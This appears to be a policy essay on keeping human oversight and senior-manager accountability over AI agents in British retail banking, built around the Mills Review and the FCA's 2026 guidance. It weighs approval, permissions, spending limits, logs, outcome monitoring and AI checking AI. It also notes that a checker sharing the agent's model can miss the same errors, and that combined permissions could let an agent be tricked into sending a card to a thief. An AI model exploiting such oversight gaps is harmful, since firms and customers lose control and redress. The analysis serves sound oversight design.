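The most detailed British discussion of this problem is *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), which the FCA published on 6 July. The board had asked Sheldon Mills, an FCA executive director, how AI could change retail financial services by 2030. He received 140 written submissions and made seven main recommendations, which the FCA is free to reject.

Mills describes a spectrum of five roles a person can have as AI takes over more of a task. The table applies them to money-laundering checks, using his examples, and gives his view of how well the rules on senior managers' accountability work at each step.

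| Person's role | What happens in a money-laundering check | How well the accountability rules work |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | An analyst asks AI to summarise a customer's file | Well |
| Collaborator | An investigator and AI build the case file together | Well |
| Consultant | AI sorts the alerts and proposes which to escalate, and people set how much risk to accept | Well, though people may need to challenge the AI |
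| Approver | AI investigates and drafts a report to the authorities, and an analyst approves it | Less easily |
| Observer | AI pursues investigations and adapts its own detection methods, and people watch for declining performance | Under strain |

The name "consultant" is a little confusing, because it refers to the person whom the AI consults.

The spectrum does not match the legal test for a solely automated decision. Mills distinguishes autonomy from automation, and argues that adding AI to a loan assessment that was already automatic hardly changes what people do. The refusal of the decorator's application would therefore barely count as a move along the spectrum, although nobody read it. The law firm TLT's briefing *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services* advises firms to map their AI systems on the spectrum, but a bank that did only this could overlook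 its oldest automated decisions.

Mills expects firms to automate routine tasks that are easy to reverse and to keep stronger controls on actions that involve a lot of money or matter greatly to a customer. A person might approve an action beforehand, supervise the work as it runs, or review only the exceptions. The overdraft agent seems a good candidate for light supervision because the bank can pay a missed refund later, but only if somebody discovers the mistake.

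### Doubts about the human in the loop

Some senior officials already doubted that approval was a sound control. In May, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board thought retaining overall accountability was more important than approval. Aveni, a company with a commercial interest in automated compliance, also says the Bank believes that agents challenge the whole idea of a human in the loop, and does not think firms' traditional way of validating models can last as agents spread.

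The experiments on reviewers give these officials some support. Agents make the reviewer's job harder because they can do much more before anyone checks their work. Mills cites estimates from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, of the longest software tasks that leading models could finish with about a 50% chance of success. In March 2024 these tasks took a person about four minutes, but by February 2026 they took 12 hours, which is too much work for a reviewer to repeat easily.

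Mills wants firms to keep human oversight but argues that having a person "in the loop" is not enough. He says a firm must also establish that person's role, what information they get, when they can intervene, how they record a challenge and where they take it. TLT recommends that firms document all this now, particularly for credit, complaints and compliance.

Approval can still work well for a small number of serious decisions. According to Slaughter and May, Mills would let the FCA's own AI reach the consultant and approver levels but not the observer level, so that human supervisors remain responsible for key decisions. An official who approves one enforcement action a week can read the evidence, unlike the bank employee with a minute for each complaint.

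Overall accountability mostly takes effect after the harm, so it protects customers only if the prospect of being held responsible makes a manager act sooner. It also does not replace data protection law. A bank whose agent refuses loans on its own must still give applicants the safeguards for solely automated decisions, however clearly it has assigned responsibility for the agent.

### Reasonable steps for a manager who can't see everything

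In British finance, overall accountability rests mainly on the Senior Managers Regime. A regulated firm makes named people responsible for the key areas of its business, and regulators must approve their appointments. A formal statement lists each person's responsibilities. A senior manager must take "reasonable steps" to prevent rule breaches in her area. If the firm breaks a rule there, the regulator can penalise her personally, but it must show that she did not take those steps.

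The penalty is personal because, as Mills points out, a firm racing to adopt AI might treat fines as a cost of doing business. A manager whose own career is at stake would find that harder to do.

A manager can take "reasonable steps" without inspecting everything. A head of complaints with 100 staff doesn't read every letter they write. She trains them, reads a sample, watches the figures and acts when something looks wrong. She could supervise an agent in much the same way, so her inability to see everything it does is a weaker objection than it first appears.

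But the comparison with staff has limits. An agent that misapplies the policy on illness may mishandle all 20,000 cases, whereas an employee would mishandle only her own. Experienced staff may also tell their manager that a policy is treating people badly. And a supplier can change the model behind an agent overnight, which is like replacing the bank's whole complaints department without training the new staff. An agent's manager therefore probably needs to do more before the launch, repeat the tests after every material change, and be able to stop the agent quickly, as trading firms must be able to stop their algorithms.

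In 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, former chief information officer of the bank TSB, £81,620 over a 2018 computer migration that went badly wrong. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure TSB managed its outsourcing properly, including getting enough assurance that the supplier was ready. The case did not involve AI, but a manager who accepts a supplier's word that its agent is safe would be in a similar position.

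Suppose that the bank's staff used to uphold 40% of complaints about overdraft charges, and that the agent upholds 25%. The bank then makes 3,000 fewer refunds a month, which saves it £150,000 if the average refund is £50. One manager reads this in her monthly report and is pleased with the saving. Another has experienced staff decide 200 of the refused complaints afresh, and pauses the agent when they disagree with it in 50 cases. Neither manager saw the agent's individual actions, but the second has much better evidence of having taken reasonable steps.

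Mills thinks the accountability regime works well when the person is an operator, collaborator or consultant. He warns that when the person is an approver or observer, a lack of guidance could open a gap between an AI system's results and anyone who could be held responsible or exercise meaningful control. He expects better testing tools, and perhaps more transparent models, to narrow that gap. None of the firms he consulted wanted a different system of accountability, but many wanted to know what steps would count as reasonable.

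### The FCA's October examples and November statement

The FCA has tried to answer such questions without writing special rules for AI. According to BCLP, a law firm, the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, reaffirmed this approach in December 2025 because the technology changes "every three to six months". He said the regulator would intervene only in "egregious failures that are not dealt with". The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) reported that another FCA executive, Jessica Rusu, said that month that the regulator would use existing rules, including the Senior Managers Regime, to hold bosses responsible for wrongdoing involving agents.

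Early in 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee recommended that the FCA publish comprehensive, practical guidance by the end of the year. On 19 October the regulator published *AI in financial services* (FCA, 2026), a set of examples of good practice and areas for improvement. The examples come from its supervision, its contact with industry and its AI Lab, where firms test AI systems with the regulator's help. Firms that apply to the Lab are probably more careful than average, so the good practice may be less common than the examples suggest.

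A briefing by the law firm Latham & Watkins, in LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), explains that the examples cover three areas:

- **The Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers.** The Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. The bank with the overdraft agent could show this by comparing refunds for customers who mention illness with those for everyone else, and by checking that the letters make sense to them.
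- **Governance and accountability.** The bank could record which senior manager is responsible for the agent, who approved its launch, and what result would make her pause it.
- **Operational resilience.** This means keeping important services running when something fails. The bank could rehearse a day on which the agent's supplier is offline and staff have to handle the complaints.

O'Hanlon (2026) reports in *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers* that the FCA sees a risk that firms will depend too much on AI suppliers. Latham & Watkins expects supervisors to look more closely at firms' use of AI and advises firms to compare each use with the examples and be ready to produce evidence.

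The FCA gave more specific examples of human oversight in September, in its work with several firms on advanced AI and cyber security. Regulation Tomorrow (2026) lists limits on what a model may do, human approval for higher-risk actions, and controls on access to sensitive systems and data. Some firms began with a few narrow uses to find out whether they were ready for more. The firms still regarded human oversight as critical, even though AI was automating more of this work.

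On 24 November the regulator added *Our approach to Agentic AI* (FCA, 2026), which sets out what it expects of those who want to develop or deploy agents in financial services. It addresses technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms, which matters because a technology company that the FCA does not regulate has no senior manager under the regime. Mills found that about 26% of consumers trust general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT for financial advice, and that few realise they may have no formal route to compensation. He recommended that the FCA review within three to six months whether its remit still covers the right activities.

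### Whether firms know what is expected of them

In July, A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* expected the FCA to clarify how the Senior Managers Regime applies to autonomous AI. By 18 November, David Rundle (2026) had complained in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* that the October examples did little to clarify what the regulator expects. His criticism applies only to those examples, since he wrote six days before the statement on agents. American banks have even less direction, because their regulators left agents out of the new guidance on models.

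Some of the uncertainty comes from flexibility that the industry asked for, since firms can't reasonably expect precise answers that never bind them. In *Agentic AI and Regulatory Challenges* (2025), the banks' trade body UK Finance argued against premature new rules or guidance on agents. TheCityUK, another industry group, reported that some of its members wanted the FCA to work through realistic scenarios, while others feared that the answers would become rules.

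A manager who does not know what counts as a reasonable step may require an employee to approve everything, because a signature is easy to show a supervisor. She might do this even if she suspected that checking a monthly sample would find more errors. The FCA could help her more by saying when a firm may replace individual approval with sampling, and what evidence the firm would need, than by reminding her again that she is accountable.

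### The moral crumple zone

The employee who signs could also end up taking the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the blamed employee protects the system and the organisation behind it.

One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, and the pilots had to fly by hand in confusing conditions. They made serious mistakes, but years of reliable automation had also given pilots less practice at manual flying.

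At the bank, an employee with a minute for each complaint has much the same problem. If the agent wrongly refuses thousands of refunds, every refusal will have her name or a colleague's on it, and the bank can truthfully say that a person approved each one. The FCA's basic conduct rules, which include acting with due skill and care, apply to most staff in regulated firms, so she may have to defend herself to the regulator as well as her employer.

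In the 2026 drone-crash experiment, people without a meaningful choice felt less connected to the crash. An employee who can't realistically refuse to sign off may likewise feel that the result has little to do with her, and signing may not make her more careful. The experiment did not measure how carefully people worked, so this is only a plausible extension, but it weakens the case for adding approvals simply to make staff feel responsible.

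The Senior Managers Regime should reduce the problem, because it directs attention to the manager who decided that a minute was enough. But she can become a crumple zone too, because the chief executive may have fixed the launch date and the supplier may have refused to share its test results. A bank that makes her responsible for the agent should also let her delay the launch, pay for independent tests and switch the agent off.

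### What other controls can prove

Firms and regulators have proposed several controls that don't depend on a person approving each result. Each gives a supervisor different evidence.

| Control | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Which actions the agent was unable to take | Whether the permitted actions were right |
| Spending limits | The most the agent could have paid out | Whether it wrongly refused to pay |
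| Logs | What the agent did, when and with whose authority | Whether its stated reason was the real one |
| Outcome monitoring | How groups of customers fared | Why they fared that way |
| AI checking AI | That every case had a second check | Mistakes that both systems make |

Permissions are most useful for restricting actions that are hard to undo. For example, a bank can let an agent read accounts and pay refunds, but not close an account. The bank also has to consider combinations of permissions, because an agent that may change a customer's address and order a replacement card could be tricked into posting the card to a thief, even though each action is harmless by itself.

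Spending limits need to cover totals, as Citigroup learned from its basket of shares. A limit of £200 per refund still allows the agent to pay out £4 million on 20,000 complaints. The bank normally refunds about £400,000 a month, so it might stop the agent at £500,000. But an agent that refused everyone because of a fault would never reach that limit, so spending limits protect the bank's money much better than they protect customers.

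Logs let a supervisor reconstruct a case and can prove, for example, that the agent opened the customer's hospital letter before refusing her. The agent's explanation is less reliable evidence, because it is another output of the model and can sound convincing without being correct. A log of one case also can't show whether the agent is consistent. The bank could test this by submitting the same complaint ten times. If the agent paid the refund seven times and refused it three, customers with identical complaints would be getting different answers, even if every log looked sensible.

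**Outcome monitoring** comes closest to what the Consumer Duty requires, and it can reveal problems that nobody thought to prohibit. But a fall in the refund rate from 40% to 25% could mean that the agent is too strict or that staff used to be too generous. The bank has to re-examine individual cases to find out which. Results also arrive late. Mills notes that an agent may make thousands of small decisions, and that customers may lose money before they notice.

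**AI checking AI** is the only one of these controls that examines the substance of every case at the agent's speed. Aveni argues that firms should audit every conversation an agent has, not just a sample, and that the supervisor must become part of the infrastructure. If the overdraft agent got 4% of its 20,000 monthly complaints wrong, it would make 800 errors. If a second AI system flagged 90% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones, staff would have 1,680 cases to review. At ten minutes each, that would take about 280 hours, so the bank would need two people instead of 24. Even if they corrected every error they saw, the 80 that the second system missed would remain.

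This calculation assumes that the checker catches every kind of mistake equally well. If both systems use the same underlying model, they may misread the policy on illness in the same way. Suppose half of the 800 errors come from that misreading and the checker misses all 400. It then flags only 360 errors, and 440 remain. Total flagged cases also fall, from 1,680 to 1,320, so a manager reading the monthly figures might conclude that the agent had improved.

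A checker from another supplier may help, but it could have learned similar mistakes from similar data. The bank can test for this by having experienced staff decide a random sample of the cases the checker passed. At ten minutes each, 300 cases a month would take 50 hours. Staff would then be measuring how well the automatic controls work, which is a more realistic job than catching every error themselves.

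### When the customer sends the agent

Customers may soon have their own agents, which would make approval difficult for them as well as for the bank. Mills gives the example of a customer who asks an agent to find and book a train from London to Cardiff that evening. The customer could approve that payment herself. But if she wants the agent to move her savings whenever it finds a better rate, having to approve each transfer would defeat the purpose.

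Mills proposes that a customer give an AI agent a mandate, a set of permissions with limits that she can withdraw at any time. She might let it move up to £5,000 at a time between savings accounts in her own name. Before acting on the agent's instruction, her bank would check that the mandate was genuine, still in force and broad enough to cover the transfer. This check can prove that she authorised a type of transaction, but not that she would have wanted a particular one, such as a transfer that locks up her money a week before she needs it for a deposit on a flat.

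Much of what such a system needs does not exist yet. Mills points out that the UK has no register of the companies that operate agents and no required way to verify an agent, so a bank may be unable to tell a customer's agent from an impostor. According to Pinsent Masons, the Bank of England's deputy governor Sarah Breeden has named secure consent, disputes and liability among the biggest issues for payments made by agents. In March the FCA said it would consider whether payment regulation needs to change to support these payments, according to Payment Expert (2026).

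Until someone settles who pays for an agent's mistakes, Mills expects banks to ask customers to confirm each step. The customer would then be the human in the loop, and she might approve the fortieth transfer of the year as automatically as the bank's employee approves a letter. If the money went to the wrong place, the bank could cite her confirmation.
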